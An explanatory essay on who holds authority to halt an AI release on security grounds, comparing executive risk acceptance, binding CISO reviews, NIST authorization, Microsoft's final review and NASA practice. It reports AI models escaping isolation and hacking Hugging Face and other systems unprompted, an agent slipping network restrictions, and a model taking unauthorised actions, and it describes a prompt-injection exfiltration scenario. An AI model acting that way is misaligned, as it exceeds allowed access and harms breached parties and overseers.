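# Who can halt an AI release on security grounds: executive accountability and the authority of security teams

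## What a security review is and who can stop a release

A security review of an AI system examines how people could attack it, how they could use it to attack others, and whether it could break into other systems without anyone telling it to. Reviewers may carry one out before or after release. Before release, their findings inform the launch decision, the formal choice to release the system, delay it, or release it with conditions. An executive owner, the senior manager who answers for the product's results, normally makes that decision. If the reviewers find a serious flaw and the executive wants to release the system anyway, the outcome depends on which of them has the final say.

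The problem arises in two different settings. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, has to decide whether to release a new model at all. An ordinary company or public agency usually has to decide whether to use someone else's model with its own customers, files and accounts.

### From development to a launch decision

In ordinary companies, AI adoption often starts without much process. Gu, in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, writes from experience as chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs an organisation's security function, at the consumer-health company Haleon. A commercial team wants to summarise customer feedback, or a legal team wants to get through contracts faster. The company then has to work out what employees will type into the tool, which internal documents it can open, and whether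 the vendor keeps the prompts or trains on them. Gu wants every approved use to meet technical criteria before it goes live, including criteria for access, logging, retention and monitoring. No single team can settle these questions, because the lawyers know the contract, the security staff know the controls and the business team knows what the tool is for.

The consulting firm Deloitte advises companies to name a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each significant use of AI, and to map who can approve deployment and who can pause or restrict the system. The map treats approving and pausing as separate powers, which is sensible because different people often hold them. The CISO helps to define the controls "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome". At companies without a CISO, someone else has to take security warnings to senior management.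 In Deloitte's survey of 662 technology leaders at organisations with revenues of at least a billion dollars, 49% reported a CISO role in 2026, up from 31% in 2023.

A release decision usually involves a product team that builds the system and has a deadline to meet, a security team that looks for flaws, a chief information security officer (CISO) who speaks for the security team, and an executive owner who decides whether to release it. The chief executive can settle disputes among them. The board of directors oversees the chief executive but does not ordinarily deal with individual launches.

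At a frontier developer, the review has more steps and more of it is written down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research in a sealed test environment (a sandbox), internal deployment to staff, and external deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, staff run automated tests on each covered model before deployment and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model looks likely to cross a danger threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that remains after the planned safeguards are in place (the residual risk). The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders,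 reads both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the go/no-go decision.

A security review held at launch comes too late if a model does damage during testing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Someone would then have to decide whether to stop or continue long before there is a product to launch.

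### What counts as a security ground

The most familiar security reason to halt a release is the risk of theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, lists weights, training data and customer data among the assets the company must protect.

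Another concern is attacks on the system itself. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the system will read, and the system follows them as though its user had typed them. For a company that has given an AI agent access to its mailboxes, this is roughly as bad as having a dishonest employee.

A secure system can also be dangerous because of what its users can do with it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a forthcoming model, Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first the company had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

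AI systems can also break into other systems unprompted, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 while the company was testing their hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that the models hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that had underscored the growing risk.

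The Hugging Face case was both a break-in, which is a security matter, and a failure to make models behave as their makers intended, which developers usually call a safety matter. Developers' rules often don't separate the two. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity alongside biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement, and its security controls are in an appendix to the same rulebook. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluator METR, found protection of model weights in 11 developers' safety policies. The rules on who can stop a frontier release over a security flaw are therefore often in a document about safety, and the reviewers it names may not work for the CISO.

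### Advice, approval and override

A review is advisory if the decision-maker may set aside its findings, and binding if the release cannot go ahead without the reviewers' approval. The same staff may run the same tests in both kinds of review, so the difference shows only when the reviewers object.

An executive who goes ahead despite a known residual risk should put that decision on record. Risk acceptance is such a recorded decision, made by a named person. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* goes beyond a signature by committing the company to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Risk acceptance need not involve conflict, since every system has flaws and reviewers often agree that the remaining risk is tolerable.

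An override is a decision to go ahead with a release against a reviewer's recommendation, or without a review that the rules require. Skipping the review has to count, because otherwise an executive could avoid hearing an objection by not asking for a review.

It can be hard to tell from a rule's wording whether it is advisory or binding. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also prohibits deployment when residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce it. But the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the residual risk, so the prohibition applies only if the person who wants to launch, or that person's boss, judges the risk too high.

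### Four kinds of halt

A halt is an order to delay or restrict a release, withdraw a system already in use, or stop training or testing. These are different actions, though people speak of them together as "the power to stop a launch."

Delay is the mildest for users, who lose something they never had. It normally lies with whoever makes the launch decision.

Restriction means releasing the system only to some people. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners before anyone else. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) reports that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Stan calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance.

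Withdrawing a system is harder than blocking its release, because by then people depend on it. OpenAI withdrew a model that its own staff were using for long, open-ended tasks, including mathematical research. The trade publication IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model's persistence gave it more chances to take unauthorised actions, and that monitoring during a limited internal rollout detected behaviour that earlier tests had missed. The company cut off access, added tests, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and brought the model back with restrictions. Recalling a product from paying customers would be much harder, so this case is weak evidence about whether a company would do it.

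Staff well below executive level can have the power to stop training or testing. Under OpenAI's revised controls, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes them, a flagged process halts without executive approval if safety and research staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A pause across the company is a separate decision. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and in September it stopped training its most advanced models again.

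An engineer may be able to stop a test run but have no say over the launch, and a director who can reverse the launch may not know how to reach that engineer.

### Authority, ability and accountability

Formal authority is the right, under an organisation's rules or the law, to order a halt. Practical ability is the means to make the halt happen. Accountability is having to answer for the result. In a small firm one person may hold all three, but in other organisations they may be split between several people.

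OpenAI's September pause followed a test that the company had the authority to stop but did not stop promptly. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that on 20 September an AI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but this does not shorten the time an organisation takes to work out who should make that decision.

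The GPT-5.6 request is closer to ability without formal authority. Stan describes a request to the company, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. That put officials in a position to decide who got the model. Their ability came from leverage over the company, not access to its servers, so this is a looser example than an engineer with a password.

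The clearest example of accountability without authority is a company, OpenAI Ireland Limited. It is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and, under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is accountable for compliance with the EU's code of practice for such models. Its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. However, the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for how deployment decisions are made. The *Preparedness Framework* assigns the go/no-go decision to the chief executive or a delegate and lists no role in it for OpenAI Ireland's directors.

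### A flaw found on a Tuesday

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose an insurer plans to launch an AI agent on Friday. The agent reads customers' claims, looks up their policies and pays out small sums. On Tuesday the security team finds that a claimant can make the agent email other customers' records to an outside address by hiding instructions in an uploaded document. The fix will take two weeks. The executive owner is the head of claims, who has already paid for the advertising.

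Suppose the review is advisory and the CISO recommends waiting. The head of claims may agree, which delays the agent's launch by at least eleven days. The head of claims may instead launch on Friday with uploads switched off, which closes this route for an attacker but removes a feature that customers were promised. Or the head of claims may launch on Friday as planned, with a signed risk acceptance on file. This overrides the CISO's recommendation but is within the rules, and the CISO can only complain to the chief executive.

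If the review is binding, the head of claims has to negotiate for the CISO's approval, and the CISO decides whether to allow the version without uploads. If the chief executive can overrule the CISO on appeal, the review is binding on the head of claims but only advisory for the chief executive. If engineers on the claims team can put the agent live by themselves, the CISO's veto is only formal, and the CISO should find out who holds the passwords needed to release it.

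The company might also have a board committee that can order a halt regardless of management's view, as OpenAI does with its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee can act only on what it is told, and it has three days. If the CISO may approach it directly and its members can talk by phone on Thursday, they can stop the launch. If the concern must go through the chief executive to a meeting next month, the agent will already have been handling claims for weeks, and the committee will have to decide whether to withdraw it rather than whether to delay it.

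There are three main views on how the insurer should arrange this. The first is that executives should decide and security should advise, because only the executive has to weigh a possible breach against the downsides of delay. The second is that security teams should be able to stop a release themselves, because someone with a launch date to meet is badly placed to judge a warning. The third is that the final decision should belong to a board committee or public authority outside management. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on facts. How often do executives set aside warnings that later prove right, and does a near launch date make this more likely? Would security staff with a veto use it sparingly, or would product teams learn to withhold information from them? Can people outside management find out enough, soon enough, to act before release? Do executives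 who override a warning face consequences when things go wrong?

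## The view that executives should decide and security should advise

Under this view, the insurer's security review should be advisory, and the head of claims should decide whether the agent goes live on Friday, because that decision depends on more than security.

A CISO can explain how an attacker would get customers' records out of the agent, but is less likely to know how many claims are waiting, what the company has promised its customers, or what two weeks of delay would cost. The head of claims already knows these things and can learn about the flaw from the CISO's report. People who hold this view can consider security important and still think that a flaw is one drawback among several, and that someone who sees only the flaw can't judge whether to accept it.

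Supporters of this view also think that whoever answers for a result should make the decision that leads to it. The consulting firm BCG reports that half of the chief executives it surveyed say their jobs are on the line if they get AI wrong. It recommends that business unit heads own the risks in their own functions while the CISO sets standards. If the CISO could block a launch, a unit head would answer for a target missed because of the CISO's decision. But TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports that CISOs could take the blame for AI incidents they can't prevent, and that experts say their authority must match their accountability. Both sides accept that principle. It can't settle the dispute because a company can satisfy it either by giving the CISO a veto or by no longer blaming the CISO for launches that other people approved.

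A CISO with a veto might also use it too often. If the agent succeeds, the head of claims gets the credit, but if it leaks customers' records, people will ask why security let it through. Waiting is therefore safer for the CISO, however small the flaw. But repeatedly stopping launches also hurts the CISO, which weakens this argument. BCG points out that when nothing bad happens, it is hard to prove that spending on prevention was worthwhile. Similarly, a CISO who delays a launch and then sees no breach will struggle to show that the delay was worthwhile, and will have annoyed the head of claims.

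The last argument is that people avoid a department that mainly says no. *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026), by IANS, a firm that advises security chiefs, assumes that employees will find ways to use AI whatever the policy and concludes that security should build safe channels for it. Similarly, a product team that expects security to refuse a launch could bring it in late and tell it little, leaving the CISO unable to give good advice either.

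### Who holds the view

The research and advisory firm Gartner is the best-known source of this advice to chief information security officers (CISOs). Hollis (2025), in *FAQs Evolving Insights on AI Risk and Governance for CISOs*, tells them to influence AI governance but "resist taking a leadership role or sole responsibility" for it, because companies often expect more of CISOs on AI than the role covers. Hollis says they should insist on being included in governance, explain the security risks of different ways of deploying AI, and advise on how to use it securely. But Hollis does want CISOs to lead on cybersecurity itself, and Murphy (2025), in Gartner's *A CISO's Guide to AI Cyber Stewardship*, likewise tells them to lead the management of AI-related cyber risk. This advice is about governance in general, so it supports an advisory role in a particular launch decision only by extension.

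In the same set of answers as Hollis, Alicia Booker-Carney argues that companies tend to miss risks from outside suppliers because the business owner who wanted the contract expects the security team to handle them. She therefore holds the business owner accountable from the first assessment to the end of the contract. If she is right, a veto for security could make the problem worse by giving product managers even less reason to look for flaws themselves.

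Much professional guidance makes the same point by telling security teams to be enablers and not blockers. Gartner's *AI Cybersecurity Leadership* describes the challenge as securing a company's AI ambitions "without slowing down business progress". ITWeb, a technology news site, says the goal is to weigh risk against business outcomes instead of avoiding it entirely. But the slogan is compatible with a good deal of blocking. IANS uses the heading "From Blocker to Enabler" above a poll in which 56% of security executives said they block most AI tools and allow a list of exceptions. IANS also disagrees with Gartner about who should lead, and concludes that the AI mission belongs to the CISO.

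The US government took up the same language in 2025. In a White House budget office memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to redefine AI governance as an enabler of innovation. Agency heads must be able to delegate accountability for risk acceptance to officials throughout the agency, so that it can act quickly. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) recast agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". But the memorandum also requires an agency to stop using an AI system with significant effects on the public if it can't properly reduce the system's risks, even when the responsible official wants to keep it.

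This view assumes that someone answers for the result, and often nobody clearly does. When Gartner (2024) asked organisations who was accountable for their AI initiatives, only a quarter of respondents aligned on a clear role. Practice may have improved since, but Deloitte still warned in 2026 that shared responsibility shouldn't mean ambiguous accountability. If three executives each think another one owns an agent, leaving the decision to the owner means in practice that the agent launches unless somebody objects loudly.

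### Authorization to operate

The most developed form of this view is older than today's AI systems. A US federal agency may not put an information system into use until a senior official has signed an authorization to operate. NIST, the US government's standards agency, sets out the procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), usually known as SP 800-37.

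The process begins with a control assessor, who tests the system's safeguards and reports what is wrong, how serious it is and how to fix it. The system owner, the manager responsible for the system, may write a rebuttal, but this doesn't change the findings. If the owner fixes something, the assessor tests it again and adds the new result to the report, leaving the original in place. The owner then puts together a package with the security plan, the assessor's report and a schedule for fixing the remaining problems.

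The package goes to the authorizing official, who consults the agency's security chief and the people who assess risk across the agency, weighs the risk against the agency's need for the system, and decides. Only this official can accept the risk. A deputy may do all the other work but may not make or sign the decision. NIST allows the agency's security chief to serve as that deputy.

An authorization usually comes with conditions and an end date. If the official refuses to sign, the system stays off, and if it is already running, all activity stops. The official can also revoke an authorization later, for instance if the system's owner breaks the conditions or monitoring shows that the risk has grown. A new official has to review the file and either sign again or reopen the question. As a result, a current official is always responsible for the risk, which is not the case at many companies.

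The assessor advises the official, whose decision binds the system owner. NIST (2021) explains that the owner and the official must be different people so that nobody approves their own system. But the official typically controls the system's budget or runs the operations it serves, and NIST lets the business owner take the role. At the insurer, the manager who built the agent couldn't sign for it, but the head of claims could. Agencies can choose someone more detached. At CMS, which runs Medicare and Medicaid, the chief information officer signs. The official also decides how independent the assessor has to be, so the person receiving the advice has some control over who gives it.

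An agency can also share the decision through a joint authorization. Several officials accept the risk together, and the authorization lasts only while they agree. If one of them were the security chief, security would in effect have a veto.

AI products now reach agencies through this system. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August through ChatGPT Enterprise. That product was already authorized under FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services. The models arrived weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous digital attack. Under NIST's rules, an agency that relies on someone else's authorization still needs its own official to accept the risk of using the product. New threat information or an upgraded component may prompt another review, but each organisation defines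 its own triggers. If those triggers are loose, an agency can start using a much more capable model under an official's approval of an earlier one.

The usual complaint is that the procedure takes too long. *Outpaced* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a major barrier to getting software to the military. It quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf" waiting for authorization. The officer's account supports the claim that delays also harm people. But it fits poorly with the claim that executives will prevent delays, because in this procedure the decision already belongs to an official who typically wants the system. CSET attributes the delays to the underlying legal authorities, competing incentives and governance structures, most of which would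 remain if someone else made the decision.

### What two weeks are worth

The main objection to executive control is that when an executive is wrong, other people bear much of the loss. Invented figures for the insurer's agent illustrate this.

Suppose the two-week delay costs the company $2 million. Launching on Friday carries a 5% chance of a serious breach, and the fix would cut that to 1%. A breach would do $100 million of damage, of which the company would bear $30 million in repairs, compensation and lost business, and customers and other outsiders would bear the other $70 million. Waiting lowers the risk by four percentage points, so it is worthwhile if 4% of the loss exceeds the cost of the delay.

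| | Company | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if a breach happens | $30m | $70m | $100m |
| Expected saving from waiting (4%) | $1.2m | $2.8m | $4m |
| Cost of the delay | $2m | $0 | $2m |
| Net result of waiting | −$0.8m | +$2.8m | +$2m |

Waiting would cost the company $2 million and save it an expected $1.2 million, so it launches. Waiting would save society as a whole $4 million, so the launch ought to wait. A careful, well-informed head of claims could still make this mistake. Better advice from the CISO about how well the fix works wouldn't change the decision, because even a perfect fix that removed the whole 5% risk would save the company only $1.5 million.

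The head of claims may also have a personal reason to launch. Suppose a $200,000 bonus depends on launching on Friday, and a breach blamed on the decision would cost the head of claims $1 million in future pay. At a 4 percent chance of a breach, the expected personal loss is $40,000, far less than the bonus. The head of claims would then launch even if the company stood to lose far more than $30 million.

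The figures can also favour launching. If customers would lose $2.5 million by waiting two more weeks for their money, the full cost of delay is $4.5 million, and launching is better for society as a whole. The probabilities matter just as much, and they are guesses. If the flaw adds one and a half percentage points of risk instead of four, waiting saves society $1.5 million, less than the $2 million it costs. An executive who wants to launch will find the lower guess persuasive, which is a good reason for NIST's rule that nobody may rewrite the assessor's original findings.

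The same arithmetic shows why people worry about a veto. If the company's cost of delay rose to $10 million and nothing else changed, launching would clearly be right, but a CISO who bears none of that cost and expects some blame for a breach would still want to wait.

### Changing what the executive stands to lose

Supporters of executive control can accept all this and reply that the company should correct the executive's incentives and let the executive keep the decision. Their case then depends on whether the company can change those incentives enough.

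Signed risk acceptance is the cheapest option. It makes it harder for the head of claims to say later that nobody mentioned the flaw, but it doesn't change the cost of the delay, the chance of a breach or the company's share of the damage. If there is a one-in-four chance that anyone would trace a breach to the decision without a signature, launching costs the head of claims an expected $10,000. If a signature makes tracing certain, the expected cost rises to $40,000, which is still a fifth of the bonus. A signature may make people read the CISO's report more carefully, but on these figures it wouldn't stop the launch.

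The form could also list the losses the signer should count. NIST requires the authorizing official to consider the risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency. A head of claims who followed that instruction would use the $100 million figure and wait. A private company could copy the wording, but its head of claims would lose nothing by ignoring it. NIST also notes that authorizing officials may have "narrow or localized perspectives" and not fully understand the risks they are taking on for the whole organisation. Its remedy is to have them consult a group or official with a wider view before they sign, but they may set that advice aside too.

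Liability has a larger effect because it increases the company's share of the loss. If courts or regulators made the insurer pay another $20 million after a breach, its share would rise to $50 million and waiting would save it $2 million, equal to the cost of the delay. Any larger payment would favor waiting. But this assumes the company always pays. If it expected to pay only half the time, the extra bill would have to exceed $40 million to have the same effect. A company also can't pay more than it has, so a small firm handling sensitive records might go bankrupt long before it had covered the harm. How far the law now holds companies and executives liable is a separate question.

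Insurance can weaken the company's financial incentive to wait. Suppose the company has a policy that covers $25 million of its $30 million loss, at a premium fixed in January. It now bears only $5 million of a breach, so waiting saves it only $200,000. A cyber insurer that knew about the flaw could add a fair surcharge for launching on Friday of 4% of $25 million, or $1 million, which would bring the saving from waiting back to $1.2 million. A fair surcharge can't raise the saving further, because the insurer charges only for losses it would have to pay. Those don't include the $70 million that outsiders would lose, unless the law first makes the company liable for it.

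Tying pay to security changes the executive's incentives but not the company's. The board could remove the date from the bonus or take back pay after a breach. With only four percentage points of risk at stake, though, the head of claims would have to stand to lose more than $5 million to outweigh a $200,000 bonus. Either change would help if the company would rather wait and the executive would rather launch. In the example, however, the company also prefers to launch. A board that designed the bonus purely for shareholders would want the head of claims to compare $1.2 million with $2 million, and the agent would still go live on Friday. Better pay rules could change that only if the board counted customers' losses as well as the company's own, and without liability it has little financial reason to do so.

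## The view that security teams should be able to stop a release

A signed form and a redesigned bonus did not stop the insurer's agent from going live on Friday. People who favour a binding review would take the decision away from the head of claims and keep the agent off until the CISO approved it, however strong the business case.

A CISO with the power to stop the launch would still approve it if they made the same comparison as the company, between an expected saving of $1.2 million and a delay costing $2 million. A binding review therefore needs both a reviewer with the power to refuse and a written standard that doesn't depend on the launch date, for example that no claimant may be able to reach another customer's records.

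### The argument and the objections to it

The argument has three premises:

1. The launch date is certain, while the breach is only possible.
2. The company rewards the executive owner for meeting the date.
3. Executives will ignore advice that costs them nothing to ignore, above all when the stakes are high.

If all three are true, advice fails in the launches where it matters most, so the review has to bind.

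The head of claims knows what will happen if the agent isn't live on Friday, while a breach may never happen, or may happen in a year, when someone else runs claims. But executives deal with possible losses all the time, and an insurer prices them for a living. A 4% chance of losing $30 million should count for much less than a certain loss of $30 million. So the first premise must be the stronger claim that people with a deadline discount the possible loss too heavily.

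One reply to the second premise is that the company can change what it rewards, as Microsoft has tried to do. Another is that the CISO's incentives are also skewed, because they favour delay. A veto would then replace one biased decision-maker with another, and the better choice would depend on whose mistakes do more harm.

As for the third premise, an executive who has to sign a risk acceptance does face some consequence for ignoring advice, although for the head of claims it was small compared with the bonus. Finding out whether executives ignore advice most when it matters most requires looking at their record. The usual example is the Challenger launch of 1986, which managers approved after engineers had objected, but one disaster can't show how common this is.

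Even if the premises are true, a veto may not fix the problem. An executive who can ignore a bad report has little reason to fight over its wording, but one who needs the reviewer's signature will dispute the severity rating, ask for a second assessor, or bring up the security team's budget. Unless reviewers are protected from this pressure, a veto could produce softer findings than non-binding advice would. The organisations that have tried binding reviews have had to add many other rules.

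### Microsoft's final security review

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, the procedure its teams follow to make software secure from design to release, includes a final review. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 14. Stage 9*, part of a handbook on the procedure, the central security team conducts this review, and a product must pass it before it ships.

Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a guide from 2012, sets out the steps of the final review. The product team schedules the review four to six weeks before release. The review can't begin until the team has finished the earlier security work, including bug reviews, automated checks and threat models, which describe how someone might attack the product. A security advisor then checks that the threat models are up to date, re-examines the security issues that the team postponed or rejected, and confirms the results of the automated checks. The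 review takes between a few days and six weeks. A team that can't meet a requirement may ask the advisor for an exception, preferably long before the final review, and the advisor grants it if the overall risk is tolerable.

If the team fixes everything, the advisor certifies the product. If the team and the advisor agree on a compromise, the product passes with exceptions, which the team must log and correct in the next release. If they can't agree, the advisor can't approve the product and the team can't release it. The team must then fix what it can or take the dispute to higher management.

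The advisor and the team write a single report together, describing the risk and the business reasons for going ahead. It typically goes to the executive who runs the business unit and the executive responsible for security across the company. The joint report is a good idea because neither side can send management its own version of the facts. A team that ships without the sign-off, or wrongly claims to be exempt, fails the review immediately, and the matter goes straight to senior executives.

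The review binds the product team but not the executives above it. The guide has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two executives. A product with known vulnerabilities rated Critical through Low may not pass the review, but the advisor can grant exceptions for unresolved security issues. How strict the review is in practice depends on how freely advisors grant these exceptions.

According to Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*, new builds of its online services still go through a final review before anyone can approve a release, and central tools track which services, features and models need one.

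### The Secure Future Initiative

Reviewing new releases does little for weaknesses in systems that are already running. In 2023 intruders used a stolen signing key to read customers' email on Microsoft's Exchange service, and a federal review board later criticised the company severely. Microsoft had already started the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, and it expanded the programme the following spring. In *Security above all else* (2024), the company pledged to put security ahead of all other features and to base part of senior leaders' pay on meeting security milestones.

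Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft named 13 deputy CISOs, each responsible for a segment such as Azure, gaming or AI. They sit on a new governance council and, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, report directly to the company's CISO. Reporting outside the product teams should make it easier for the deputy for AI to disagree with the people who build AI products. But Microsoft's 2026 annual report shows that the CISO reports to the executive vice president for cloud and AI, who runs a large part of the product business. The council approves the company's security risk assessment and decides how much risk is appropriate, but the annual report doesn't list approving individual releases among the council's duties.

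ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* describes a plan to tie a third of the individual-performance part of Microsoft executives' bonuses to a review of their security work by the board's compensation committee, with an outside party's opinion. In fiscal 2025, security made up 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's $7.5 million target cash bonus, according to Microsoft's proxy statement. The board scored his security work at 140% of target, out of a possible 200%, so that part paid about $1.05 million of his $9.56 million bonus.

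Nadella's total pay that year was $96.4 million (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). A security score of zero would have cost him about 1% of it. Most of the rest was stock, and the business measures for the three-year stock award that finished that year covered revenue, subscribers and product use, but not security. In fiscal 2026 his total pay fell to $90.6 million, partly because weaker Xbox revenue reduced his bonus. Putting 1% of pay at risk is unlikely to change many launch decisions at the top. Accountability for security may have more effect lower down, since Microsoft also made security part of every employee's annual performance review.

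Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says three of the programme's objectives have met their targets, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. Phishing-resistant sign-in protection now covers 99.97% of user and device pairs, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). None of these figures measures how often reviewers stopped a release. They are good evidence that executives can get security work done when they make it a priority, which supports the advisory view at least as much as this one.

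### Stop-work authority

Some industries let almost anyone stop work. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the station.

US rules for offshore oil and gas have required something similar since 2013. Everyone on a facility must have the authority to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, without fear of reprisal. Whoever receives the order must obey it immediately. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and there must be a written record of that decision.

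This makes stopping easy and restarting hard. A worker who has reason to think a danger is imminent can stop without permission or proof, and a mistaken stop may waste no more than an hour. OpenAI has a similar rule, which halts a flagged process unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This approach suits training and testing better than launches, because a flaw in an agent that nobody has switched on isn't an imminent danger, and halting a launch for two weeks is much more disruptive than stopping a drill for an hour.

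The right to stop work also has no effect if people don't use it. Company policy gave it to workers on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, and nobody used it in time. To use it, people on a rig have to recognise the danger and then stop a job that their bosses want finished.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements and any waivers of them, while also being responsible for cost and schedule.

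The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who issued warrants to individual engineers for particular technical areas. Within a few years it replaced the warrants with a system run mainly through its field centres. Engineering, safety and medical authorities there have their own funding and a chain of command separate from the project's. Before a project can accept a remaining safety risk, the relevant authority must agree that the risk is acceptable and the project manager must formally accept it. If people's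 safety is at stake, those who would bear the risk, or their representative, must also consent. Disputes can go up both chains of command as far as NASA's administrator.

This arrangement is weaker than what the board asked for, because the authority is spread across the organisation that builds and flies the spacecraft, and the administrator can overrule it. In June 2006 the administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety, who had both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. He did so partly because further delay would put pressure on later flights to the space station. The two officials said publicly that they feared for the shuttle but thought the crew could shelter at the station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched in July and came back safely.

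One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right about the risk, but the episode is close to what an override should look like. The reviewers voted no on the record, the person at the top openly overruled them and gave reasons, and everyone knew who would answer for a disaster. The consent requirement would be harder to copy, because nobody could speak for the insurer's customers before the launch.

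### What a binding review needs

Suppose the insurer's rules give the CISO a veto, but the head of claims still wants to launch on Friday without fixing the flaw or persuading the CISO. The rules also have to address the ways the head of claims could get around the veto.

If the CISO reports to the head of claims, or to someone with the same sales target, that boss can make it very unpleasant to refuse a release without ever overruling the CISO. The CISO therefore has to report to someone outside the product organisation, and the funding for security has to come from outside it too, as the Columbia board recognised. Microsoft's deputy CISOs meet this condition with respect to the product teams, but its CISO meets it less clearly.

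A team can also avoid a security veto by never asking for a review. If the agent goes live unless somebody objects, that team will usually be able to launch, so the release has to stay blocked until the reviewer signs. The rule must also cover teams that call their product a pilot or a minor update, which is why Microsoft's guide treats a false claim of exemption as a failed review.

A written default won't keep the agent off if engineers on the claims team can switch it on themselves. The release system has to block any build that lacks the reviewer's approval, and the product team must not be able to change that setting. Large companies find it difficult to apply this kind of control everywhere. At Microsoft, engineering defaults stop 83% of software pipelines from fetching components from unapproved sources, but not the other 17%.

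The head of claims could also wait until Thursday evening to hand over the agent. The CISO would then have to refuse a product that may be fine or approve one that nobody has examined, and a reviewer who refuses everything that arrives late will soon lose colleagues' support. Microsoft's four to six weeks are much longer than the insurer's three days, but they would be hard to keep for an AI product that changes every week. Automated review may help. Microsoft's engineers have confirmed more than 90% of the findings from an AI system that looks for combined weaknesses in the company's cloud services. But someone still has to judge which findings should stop a release, and a team of two can't do that for forty products.

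If none of this works, the company can replace its CISO. A veto does little if reviewers lose their jobs for using it, and the threat of dismissal can deter them even if it is rarely carried out. Requiring board approval to remove a CISO would help, as would a rule against reprisals like the one that applies offshore. These protections will sometimes keep a poor reviewer in place, but that does less harm if management can overrule particular refusals.

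The rules should allow an appeal to the chief executive, because without any override a mistaken CISO could hold up a harmless product indefinitely. But only someone senior to both sides of the dispute should be able to override the CISO, and they should have to give their reasons in writing. If a phone call is enough, overrides will become routine and nobody will remember who made them. Even a written override gives little protection when the chief executive is the person who wants the launch. That would be unusual at an insurer with forty products, but it may be normal at a frontier developer about to release its main model.

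### Proposals for AI companies

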